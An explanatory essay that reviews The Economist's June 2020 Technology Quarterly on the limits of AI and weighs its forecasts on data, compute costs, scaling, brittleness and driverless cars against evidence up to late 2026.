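# The Economist's 2020 Technology Quarterly on the limits of artificial intelligence

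## What The Economist published in June 2020

*Steeper than expected* is a set of articles on the limits of artificial intelligence (AI), published by The Economist, a weekly news magazine based in London. It was one of the magazine's Technology Quarterlies, which appear four times a year and each cover a single technology. Tim Cross, a journalist at the magazine, wrote the articles, which were published online on 11 June 2020 and in the print edition of 13 June. He argued that organisations were finding AI harder to use than its promoters had promised, and that the dominant technique had shortcomings that only a further breakthrough would remove.

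Six of the articles are easy to identify:

- *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, headed "Reality check" in print, is the overview. It has the whole argument in brief and nearly all the forecasts.
- *For AI, data are harder to come by than you think* covers the scarcity of suitable data, the labour of preparing them and the traps they contain.
- *The cost of training machines is becoming a problem* deals with computing hardware and its rising price at the cutting edge.
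- *Businesses are finding AI hard to adopt* is about disappointing results outside the internet giants.
- *Driverless cars show the limits of today's AI*, or "Road block", takes self-driving vehicles as the test case for what the technique cannot do.
- *Humans will add to AI's limitations* closes the issue with the political and social limits on AI and the chance of another collapse in funding.

Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who blogs about technology, counted seven articles in the issue. The seventh was probably about medicine, because a July 2020 blog post, *A reality check on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a passage from the issue that doesn't fit the subject of any of the other six. The passage discusses medical records in unusable formats, privacy law and the difficulty of explaining a system's conclusions.

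### Machine learning and the successes of the 2010s

Strictly speaking, Cross was assessing machine learning, the branch of AI in which software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To build a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, for example, developers collect thousands of pictures and label each with the right answer, which produces labelled data. They then feed the pictures to a neural network, a mathematical structure loosely based on the brain, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. After each batch of guesses, the training procedure measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, the network gets most of the training pictures right and, if all has gone well, most new pictures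 of the same kind too.

Deep learning, the dominant method since about 2012, is machine learning with many-layered networks, in which each layer works on the output of the one before. In self-supervised learning, the labels come from the data rather than from people. For example, developers hide a word in a sentence and have the network predict it. Large language models, which are very large networks trained to predict text, learn this way. The AI company OpenAI had described one of them, GPT-3, in a paper two weeks before the Technology Quarterly came out.

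Cross attributed the boom to better algorithms, more powerful computers and the growing stock of data that a digitised society produces. Excitement began in universities in the early 2010s, when the new methods brought quick gains in recognising pictures and handling language. Internet companies, which had the computers and the data, were the first to adopt them. In January 2020 the news site Mind Matters (2020) listed the decade's milestones: IBM's Watson won the American quiz show "Jeopardy!" in 2011, Google unveiled a deep-learning system that recognised images of cats in 2012, and image-recognition systems outscored people on ImageNet, a standard test, in 2015. The best-known success came in 2016, when a program built by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Tens of millions of people watched, and according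 to Cross the win came years or even decades earlier than experts had expected.

The overview's charts showed private investment in AI worldwide rising from under $1bn in 2009 to $40bn in 2018. Over roughly the same period, AI's share of all academic papers rose from about 1.75% to 2.75%, with a dip in between. Cross called machine learning a general-purpose technology, one that can affect a whole economy, and gave examples from classifying birdsong to preventing fraud. He also described a study from January 2020 in which an AI system picked out 100 molecules as possible antibiotics, one of which proved potent.

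### The two earlier winters

He based his caution on AI's two earlier booms, each of which had ended in what the field calls an AI winter, a period when disappointment leads funding and reputation to collapse. The field's founders in the 1950s had hoped to build human-level intelligence within a few years, or a couple of decades at most.

The closing article, *Humans will add to AI's limitations*, describes the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s. It ran on a nine-tonne IBM computer with less computing power than a modern television remote control, and it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right without being programmed to. The United States Navy paid for the work, hoping it would lead to a machine able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence.

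In 1969 two influential researchers, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published a book showing that the perceptron could not carry out certain elementary tasks. The textbook example is detecting when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and the other is 0. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, then *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t* for it to output "yes" when only one input is 1. It must also output "no" when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, and so greater than *t*, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1. Adding a layer solves the problem, but training networks with extra layers became common only in the 1980s. In the meantime work on neural networks dwindled for about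 a decade.

Researchers turned to the "symbolic" approach, which relied on formal logic and top-down reasoning, but it too delivered less than it promised. In 1973 the British government cut nearly all its AI funding because the field had not met expectations. Enthusiasm returned in the 1980s with expert systems, which encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, and with Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. Another bust followed when American officials lost patience and cut budgets. Wladawsky-Berger dates the two AI winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93.

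Both a real technical limit and the size of the promises contributed to the first setback. Funders who had paid for a conscious machine were unlikely to be satisfied with one that sorted cards. The technical limit applied to one simple design, and neural networks with more layers, the kind Cross was examining, later overcame it. The history can therefore support a warning about hype, and equally a warning against assuming that the limits of one generation of systems apply to the whole approach.

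### The argument

In the overview, Cross divided AI's difficulties into two sets, the first of them practical. The data a project needs may not exist, as when trying to track covid-19 without a full record of everyone's movements, or may contain hidden assumptions that mislead the people who use them. The newest systems need a lot of expensive compute, the calculation used to train or run a model. Large organisations also take a long time to absorb any new technology, as they did with electricity. Cross wrote that these practical problems slow the adoption of AI without necessarily reducing its potential.

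The second set concerns the algorithms. Trained systems recognise images or speech far more reliably than hand-written programs do, but in Cross's view they are pattern-recognition tools that lack abilities every biological brain has. They reason badly, struggle to generalise from the rules they find, and lack common sense. He called the result an "artificial idiot savant", excellent at well-bounded tasks but liable to go badly wrong on unexpected input. He drew a much stronger conclusion here, writing that "without another breakthrough" these drawbacks put "fundamental limits" on what AI can do.

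The two halves therefore need different evidence. Even if money, patience and better engineering overcame every practical obstacle, the second claim could still be true. Cross did not say whether a breakthrough had to be a new kind of algorithm, or whether a much larger version of an existing one would count if it behaved differently enough. Readers have to settle that before they can judge whether he was right about the second claim.

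The closing article adds a different kind of limit, which is that people who learn how powerful and fallible these systems are may refuse to trust them with important decisions and may restrict their use by law.

### What Cross reported and what he forecast

Much of the overview reports how things stood in June 2020, so later events cannot make it wrong. Self-driving cars were behind schedule. The world was short of radiologists, although Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. Doctors and officials were fighting covid-19 mostly with telephone calls, existing drugs and plastic screens. MMC, a venture-capital fund, had surveyed European AI start-ups and found that 40% did not seem to use any AI.

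The forecasts are fewer, and most of them sit in the last two paragraphs of the overview.

| Subject | What Cross forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | They "may never arrive at all" | Cars carrying the public on ordinary streets with nobody at the wheel |
| Chatbots and personal assistants | A "shallow appearance of understanding" will limit their usefulness | Language systems doing work that seems to need real understanding |
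| Jobs | Fears that computers will make radiologists or lorry drivers obsolete "seem overblown" | Employers replacing such workers on a large scale |
| Human survival | Talk of a threat to humanity seems more overblown still | Systems with dangerous abilities that their makers cannot reliably control |
| Economic growth | Extra output the size of China's economy looks "implausible" | A gain near the $16trn by 2030 that the consultancy PwC predicted |
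| Funding and enthusiasm | A full winter is "unlikely", but "an autumnal breeze is picking up" | Either a collapse of funding or an uninterrupted boom |

Some of these predictions are easier to check than others. The growth forecast has a number and a date, since PwC had predicted $16trn of growth by 2030 and McKinsey $13trn, compared with a Chinese economy of $13trn in 2018. The driverless-car prediction has neither, and no outcome could refute "may never" if it is taken literally. It is fairer to read it as serious doubt that the methods of the day would produce driverless cars. Cross was blunter about chatbots, writing that their shallowness "will limit how useful they can become". In the driverless-car article he called this an "upper bound", but he never said where the bound lay.

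The first five forecasts follow from the claim about fundamental limits and, like that claim, depend on no breakthrough coming. For the last forecast, Cross had a separate reason. He thought a winter unlikely because companies had already built the technology into products that billions of people used every day, which would remain true even if the algorithms never improved.

### The mood of the time and the reception

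Others shared Cross's doubts about AI. In October 2019 The Economist's leader *Driverless cars are stuck in a jam* blamed delays to self-driving cars on Silicon Valley hype and the limits of AI. In January 2020 the BBC asked researchers whether an AI winter was near, and Mind Matters answered "Yes, and no". The pandemic then gave companies a reason to cut experiments. On 18 June the trade publication BigDATAwire (2020) reported that firms in recession would probably demand a better return on AI projects. One of its sources said that "reality has actually bitten" and that paying for AI out of curiosity no longer worked.

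Readers mostly agreed with the Technology Quarterly. Tech Brew's *Despite Tech Challenges, AI Is Not Experiencing a "Winter" in 2020*, a newsletter item of 15 June, called the articles "compelling" and placed AI near the "trough of disillusionment". The phrase comes from the research firm Gartner's hype cycle, a curve showing how enthusiasm for a new technology rises, crashes and partly recovers. The headline was consistent with the view of Cross, who had also called a winter unlikely. As evidence that companies were still investing in AI, the newsletter cited Volkswagen's $2.6bn investment in Argo AI, a self-driving company, earlier that month.

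Other readers accepted that there was a slowdown and discussed what it meant. The law firm Reed Smith suggested in a short note, *AI autumn is coming*, that it might give policymakers more time to get the basics of regulation right. A columnist at the trade magazine Parking Today used the driverless-car article to explain what had gone wrong with the industry. Wladawsky-Berger compared the coming AI autumn to the downturn in information technology after the dot-com bubble burst, which lasted a few years before progress resumed.

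A summary of the overview on a Mexican university's website contrasted it with the view of the technologist Kai-Fu Lee, who held that the great discoveries in AI had already been made and the task now was to apply them. The summariser thought Cross had shown that applying AI was harder than Lee supposed. Lee and Cross do differ on that point, but neither was counting on a large advance in the technology itself in the next few years.

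The blog post *A reality check on Artificial Intelligence* called the issue "much needed" in July. An update on 5 August discussed the excitement over GPT-3 and quoted a critic who said the model had no internal representation of what its words meant.

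## Practical limits in data and computing power

Cross argued that AI would spread more slowly than its promoters expected because machine learning, as most companies used it in 2020, needed many labelled examples, and these were often missing, expensive to make or misleading. He also argued that the best systems needed so much computing power that only rich companies could afford to train them.

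### Missing, costly and misleading data

The main example in *For AI, data are harder to come by than you think* is Amazon Go, a chain of shops without cashiers that first opened in Seattle in 2018. Customers pick up goods and walk out, and cameras linked to an AI system work out what to charge them. The system has to keep track of people who disappear behind other shoppers, and to bill the parents when a child puts something in the family basket. Developers can use public collections of labelled pictures for ordinary image recognition, but nobody had a collection of videos of people browsing in shops. Amazon had staff use test shops, but this could not capture every way a customer might pick up a product, hesitate and put it back. So the company created virtual shoppers with graphics software and used them to train the system on unusual situations missing from the real videos.

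Even when data exist, someone has to prepare them. Cognilytica, an AI consultancy, said preparation took about 80% of the time on a typical AI project. MBH, a Chinese firm, employed more than 300,000 people to label faces, street scenes and medical scans. Cognilytica estimated that spending on labelling was at least $1.7bn in 2019 and could reach $4.1bn by 2024.

The example of misleading data came from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest x-rays and tested them on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. Of the 158,323 images, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia,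 against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

Much of the higher score could have come from recognising the hospital. A network trained to do so identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that simply rates every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image therefore scores 0.861. When the researchers tested the joint network on one source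 at a time, so that recognising the hospital could not help, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the sources. When both sources had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When the rates were 9% and 1%, it did better on new images from the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

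Cross slightly overstated the problem in writing that the system became markedly less competent in unfamiliar hospitals, since this happened in only three of the five comparisons. Networks trained on a single source did about as well on x-rays from Indiana as on those from their own source, although Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, too few to reveal a modest drop. Developers can correct some of these faults once they know about them. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to ignore the direction from which the x-ray was taken. It did better than a standard network on x-rays from outside hospitals.

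Data also go out of date, a problem known as drift. Before covid-19, buying one-way airline tickets was a good predictor of fraud, but during the lockdowns many innocent people bought them. Some facial-recognition systems struggled with masks, and automated logistics systems needed human help when demand for toilet roll and flour jumped. Data preparation was therefore a recurring expense, because companies would have to keep retraining their systems.

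### The price of the largest models

Training was getting cheaper for many simple applications, but Cross wrote in *The cost of training machines is becoming a problem* that "costs at the cutting edge are rising sharply". The article cited OpenAI's calculation that the computing power needed to train the most advanced models had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. That is about 18 doublings, which would take a little over five years at 3.4 months each.

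Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would give roughly a sixfold improvement over the same period. The remaining 50,000-fold increase had to come from using chips better suited to the work, using more of them and running them for longer. Moore's law was also slowing, because shrinking transistors was becoming harder and brought smaller benefits.

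Cross cited an estimate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst that training one language system cost about $3m. Facebook's head of AI, Jerome Pesenti, said the electricity for one of the company's most complex models cost several million dollars. Small firms could not spend that much, which was one reason investors found AI start-ups less attractive than other software companies. The Stanford researchers Christopher Manning and Fei-Fei Li were among those calling for a National Research Cloud to make computing power cheaper for those who could not afford it.

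Better chips were another possible remedy. The standard chips for machine learning were graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games. GPUs keep memory and processing apart, so they constantly move data between the two. Graphcore, a British company, put the memory next to more than 1,200 small processing cores. Its co-founder Nigel Toon estimated that its chips were ten to 50 times more efficient than GPUs, according to the passage reprinted in Graphcore's *Moore's Law, Computing Hardware and The Cost of Training Machines*.

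Cross had good reason to focus on hardware. MIT FutureTech argues in *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* that over the past 70 years, inefficient hardware has held AI back more than any shortage of ideas, data or money.

### A curve that reached America's GDP

Eighteen months after the Technology Quarterly, Lohn and Musser (2022), two analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think-tank at Georgetown University, projected the trend forward in *AI and Compute*. They assumed that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months and priced it at Google's rental rates for its AI chips.

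| Date on the curve | Cost of training the largest model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450m | |
| October 2022 | $3.5bn | The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13bn | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450bn | The Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP, applied to today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | |

Cheaper chips would hardly have changed this. Even if the price of compute halved every two years, the cost curve would still pass GDP in May 2027, because the amount of compute doubles seven times in the time the price halves once. The supply of chips would run out even sooner, since by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

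Lohn and Musser argued that the trend had to break within two or three years, not that anyone would spend such sums. They suspected that it had already broken. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days to train, while the trend had pointed to 20,000 for a model released at that time. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a computer that does a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day.

They were right that the trend would break. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates the cost of 124 systems published up to July 2022, and puts the most expensive, Minerva, at about $3.3m. The CSET curve had passed $450m half a year before that date. Costs grew about threefold a year across the whole sample, but only about 1.6-fold among the largest systems. These estimates cover only the hardware for the final training run, so the true costs could be several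 times higher, but they would still be far below the curve. By the end of June 2026, no model had cost anything close to America's GDP.

Lohn and Musser also expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specific applications than on larger models. Algorithms improved a great deal, but companies also kept building larger models, because spending could still buy large gains while growing far more slowly than the old trend.

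### Learning without labels, and the returns to size

The premise that learning needs people to label examples failed first in language, because of self-supervised learning. To explain how researchers measure a model's success at predicting text, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next word, including "chocolate". The aim of training is to reduce the loss, which for *n* words is

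*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39. If it gives them one half, the loss is 0.69.

Any page of text thus supplies hundreds of training examples without anyone having to label them. The Economist's *Huge "foundation models" are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022) explains that the method also works for pictures, video and molecular data. Labels still matter for a specific job such as finding pneumonia, but a company can adapt a foundation model that has already learned a great deal from unlabelled data.

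The case for paying for larger models came from two results already public when the Technology Quarterly appeared. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI that included the physicist Jared Kaplan published scaling laws for language models. The team had trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute increased. When data and compute were not in short supply, the loss was proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%.

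The returns diminish, since each further cut of 5% needs another doubling. But they were regular, so a company could estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it. Lohn and Musser describe OpenAI's related equations for the minimum compute needed to train a model. Compute rises faster than the number of parameters, because a larger model needs more compute for each pass through the data and also needs more data.

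GPT-3, published in May 2020, was a very large test of this pattern. It had 175bn parameters, compared with 1.5bn for its predecessor GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on 570 gigabytes of text instead of 40. Under the scaling law, this 117-fold increase in parameters should reduce the loss by about 30%. GPT-3 clearly beat GPT-2 on established tests. It could also do simple arithmetic and write computer code without specific training in either.

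Lohn and Musser calculate that training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65m on Google's chips running continuously at full speed, and consider $4.6m more realistic. The $3m that Cross had presented as a problem falls between these estimates. Whether such a sum limits progress depends on what companies expect to get for it, and the scaling laws gave them reason to expect a lot. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a 2020 forum post, discussed a thousandfold increase in spending if performance kept improving, and noted that public investment on the scale of the Apollo programme was possible in principle.

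### The Economist changes its view

In June 2020, *The Economist* presented the growing size of models mostly as a reason why AI was becoming expensive. Its August article on GPT-3, quoted in ArtsJournal's *AI That Writes Prose And Poetry Is Getting Stronger (Uh-Oh)* (2020), explained that an algorithm performs better the more text it sees and the more complex its makers can make it.

By June 2022 the magazine had put the subject on its cover. The leader, *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, said the rapidly rising cost of training had led to worries that deep learning was reaching its limits, and that some people had "fretted" about an AI winter. It said foundation models had shown that larger systems kept gaining impressive new abilities, and that "nobody knows where the limit lies". It did not mention the magazine's issue on those limits two years earlier.

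The Economist's briefing in the same issue reported that many people had expected diminishing returns from adding parameters, until experience with language models showed otherwise. "It was flabbergasting," said Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that developing AI models had become predictable.

The magazine still worried about who could pay. The leader put the cost of training PaLM, a Google model with 540bn parameters, at more than $10m, and warned that a few companies or governments might come to control the technology. According to the briefing, Nvidia's executives were already talking about models that would cost $1bn to train. Stanford was still asking for its National Research Cloud.

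### What was left of the limits by 2026

The most advanced models remain too expensive for small firms to train, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for the same ability drops several-fold each year, though the estimates are very uncertain. In September 2026 Magic, a small AI company, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese system whose parameters are public, for about $0.5m and with roughly half the compute of GPT-3. A base model has only learned to predict text, a stage called pretraining. With about $4m, Magic did better at this than every publicly available base model. It calculated that the same result would have cost over $100m with DeepSeek's methods. Magic could not compare its models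 with those of the largest American companies, which keep their base models private.

Data mattered at least as much as Cross thought, although for a different reason. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, and trained small models on every pairing. The newer collections made training 12 times more efficient, while the newer designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. The larger gain therefore came from collecting, filtering and cleaning text, the kind of chore Cross had described. The largest model they trained used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, so the ratio between the two gains may be different at full scale.

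The supply of text is finite, and larger models need more of it. Developers can filter text better or reuse it. They also rely more on a second stage of training, called reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and is rewarded when it succeeds. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, a model can produce its own training material, an approach similar to Amazon's use of virtual shoppers. Elsewhere people still have to supply examples or judge the results, and AI companies now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to do so. Labelling remained a business after self-supervised learning arrived. In 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid about $14bn for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which had grown by labelling data.

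*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates how much the second stage can add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of ability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Two of the companies in Cross's articles did less well than the technology. In 2024 Amazon removed its cashierless system from most of its larger Fresh grocery shops, and acknowledged that workers were still labelling shop videos to improve it. In January 2026 it announced that it was closing its Go shops, citing their economics rather than the cameras, though it continued to sell the system to other retailers. Graphcore never took much business from Nvidia's GPUs, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2024.

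The best recent evidence on the returns to size came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the ability of modern AI comes from training a good predictor of data, and that the loss is therefore a good measure of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. By the formula above, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

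The slow period looks rather like the limit people had worried about. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The blog adds that OpenAI's test sample was small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

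A more ordinary explanation for the sudden change is that OpenAI had engineering difficulties during the flat stretch and caught up during the steep one. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president described the March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Data from other companies would help settle the matter. In December, Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

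## Brittleness and the lack of understanding

Missing data and costly computers could slow AI down, but Cross thought the algorithms themselves would limit what it could ever do. He pointed out in *Driverless cars show the limits of today's AI* that deep learning links inputs to outputs by statistical rules drawn from the training data, so the result may be absurd when an input is unlike those data. Engineers call such situations edge cases. Cross's examples included an escaped horse on the road, a light aircraft landing on a highway and a man running out in a chicken suit.

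People usually cope with oddities without thinking. Mary Cummings, who ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, said they can do this because they reason from the top down, using what they know about the world to make sense of what they see. She called AI systems "fundamentally brittle" because they mostly cannot reason this way. Since driving and conversation are both full of oddities, Cross concluded that driverless cars might never arrive and that chatbots would improve only up to a point.

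The argument holds only if networks' failures on odd inputs persist despite more data and better engineering, and are bad enough to keep the systems from being useful.

### Starsky, stickers and strange poses

Cross opened with Starsky Robotics, a self-driving lorry firm in San Francisco that closed in March 2020. In 2019 it became the first company to run a lorry on a live highway with nobody on board, according to a farewell post by its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, quoted in Image Sensors World's *Starsky Post-Mortem* (2020). He blamed the closure on a recession in trucking and investors who preferred new features to safety work, and Gizmodo reported that a funding round had fallen through in November 2019. But he thought the biggest problem was supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled examples and which he called a "sophisticated pattern-matching tool". People had expected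 the last 10% of the work to be harder than the first 90%, he told Cross, "but not that it would be ten thousand times harder".

His account is good evidence that edge cases were expensive. The failure of one small company cannot show whether they were insoluble.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that designs stickers to fool a particular network. The program starts with photographs of a stop sign from various distances and angles. It then adjusts the colours in a few patches of the sign until the network, on average across the photographs, classifies the sign as "Speed Limit 45". The program needs full access to the network's parameters.

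The researchers put the resulting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their network, which could tell apart 17 kinds of American road sign, classified it as a 45mph speed limit sign from all 15 positions they tried. When they filmed the sign from a moving car, the network misclassified it in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A second network, tested with stickers designed for it, misclassified the sign from 80% of positions and in 87.5% of frames.

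Cross wrote that stickers could make a car misidentify the sign, but the experiment involved no self-driving system. The researchers built both networks themselves, filmed with a phone and cropped each picture by hand. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from brands that sell well in the United States, using stickers meant to keep the car from detecting a sign at all (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time.

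One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so an attack has to prevent detection at every check. An attack that worked 90% of the time on each of ten independent checks would hide the sign on only about 35% of approaches. The rest of the car therefore made the networks' vulnerability much harder to exploit.

Cross's other example from vision, a motorbike that a computer classified as a parachute or a bobsled, came from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018). The researchers took three-dimensional computer models of 30 objects found in traffic and rendered them in random positions and orientations. Google's Inception-v3 network recognised 83% of ordinary views, but for the typical object it recognised only about 3% of random ones. Turning an object by about eight degrees could change a right answer to a wrong one. Some random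 pictures were harder because they showed the object from far away, and the researchers did not measure how well people would have done.

Their attempt to fix the problem is stronger evidence for Cross's argument. They retrained a network with the strange poses included, and its error rate on random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects of the same kinds, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned how those 30 objects look from all sides, but very little about how rotation changes the appearance of objects in general.

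Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, had people and AI models choose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. On rotated objects, people scored 98.9% and the best of five networks built purely for vision scored 70.1%. The GPT-4 and Claude models of the time also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, even though the researchers had chosen nearly half the rotated pictures because they fooled another network. Gemini is also a neural network trained on examples, so this kind of failure is not inevitable in networks trained that way.

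Cross's evidence on language was a mistranslation. In 2018 Google Translate translated 18 repetitions of the word "dog" into Yoruba, a West African language, and back into English. The result was a warning that the "Doomsday Clock is at three minutes to twelve". Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, said this showed that the system did not understand the basic structure of language, such as what a noun is. The fluent nonsense was a real fault, and later chatbots shared it. But people rarely need to translate meaningless input, and how a system handles it is a poor guide to how it handles ordinary sentences.

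### The remedies and "The Bitter Lesson"

The researchers Cross consulted disagreed about what to do. Manning, of Stanford, wanted richer data. He pointed out that language models learned only from text or speech, while a baby can also use tone of voice, the direction of its parents' gaze and the physical world around it. Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist, wanted more built-in structure, since animals are born with instincts. He complained that researchers "fetishise" models that start as blank slates. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, whose explicit rules apply equally to familiar and unfamiliar cases.

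Cross contrasted them with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta and DeepMind. Sutton argued that attempts to build human understanding into computers had rarely worked, and that most progress had come from applying more computing power. He argued that minds were too complex to write into a program, so researchers should stop trying.

AI companies then followed Sutton's advice most closely, training much larger networks with few hand-written rules. They also took up Manning's idea, and the leading models now learn from pictures and sound as well as text. Marcus can point to successful hybrids, including DeepMind's Go program, which combined neural networks with an older symbolic method of searching through possible moves. Brooks's instincts have had the least influence. Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson.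 In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn from what people have written instead of from their own experience.

### Driverless cars by 2026

Cross wrote that in 2020 the few firms carrying passengers in self-driving cars kept to limited areas and relied on human safety drivers. Four months later Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a service to the public in part of Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. By November 2026 Waymo operated in 13 areas according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, or 15 according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Fortune reported that month, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week.

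In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks set three conditions for calling something an autonomous taxi: it must have no safety driver, members of the public must choose the destination and pay, and it must share ordinary streets with human drivers. Waymo meets all three. Brooks also thought passengers should be able to go anywhere a normal taxi would take them, but Waymo's passengers still can't.

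The cars also seem safer than human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's own analysis, which found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, implying about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the analysis covers 271 million driverless miles and that the gap is wider for pedestrians and cyclists.

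An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million miles, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through. That is a reason to doubt the exact percentages, but the comparison would have to be wrong by a factor of about three in the institute's study, and more than five in Waymo's, to reverse the result.

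On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, its second such halt of the year. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) notes that the cars could still use other roads.

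Roadworks and police stops are the sort of edge case Brooks and Cummings had in mind. A person who sees a row of police cars moving slowly across every lane can guess why they are there. The cars are therefore still brittle after six years of extra data, though they now drive on city streets.

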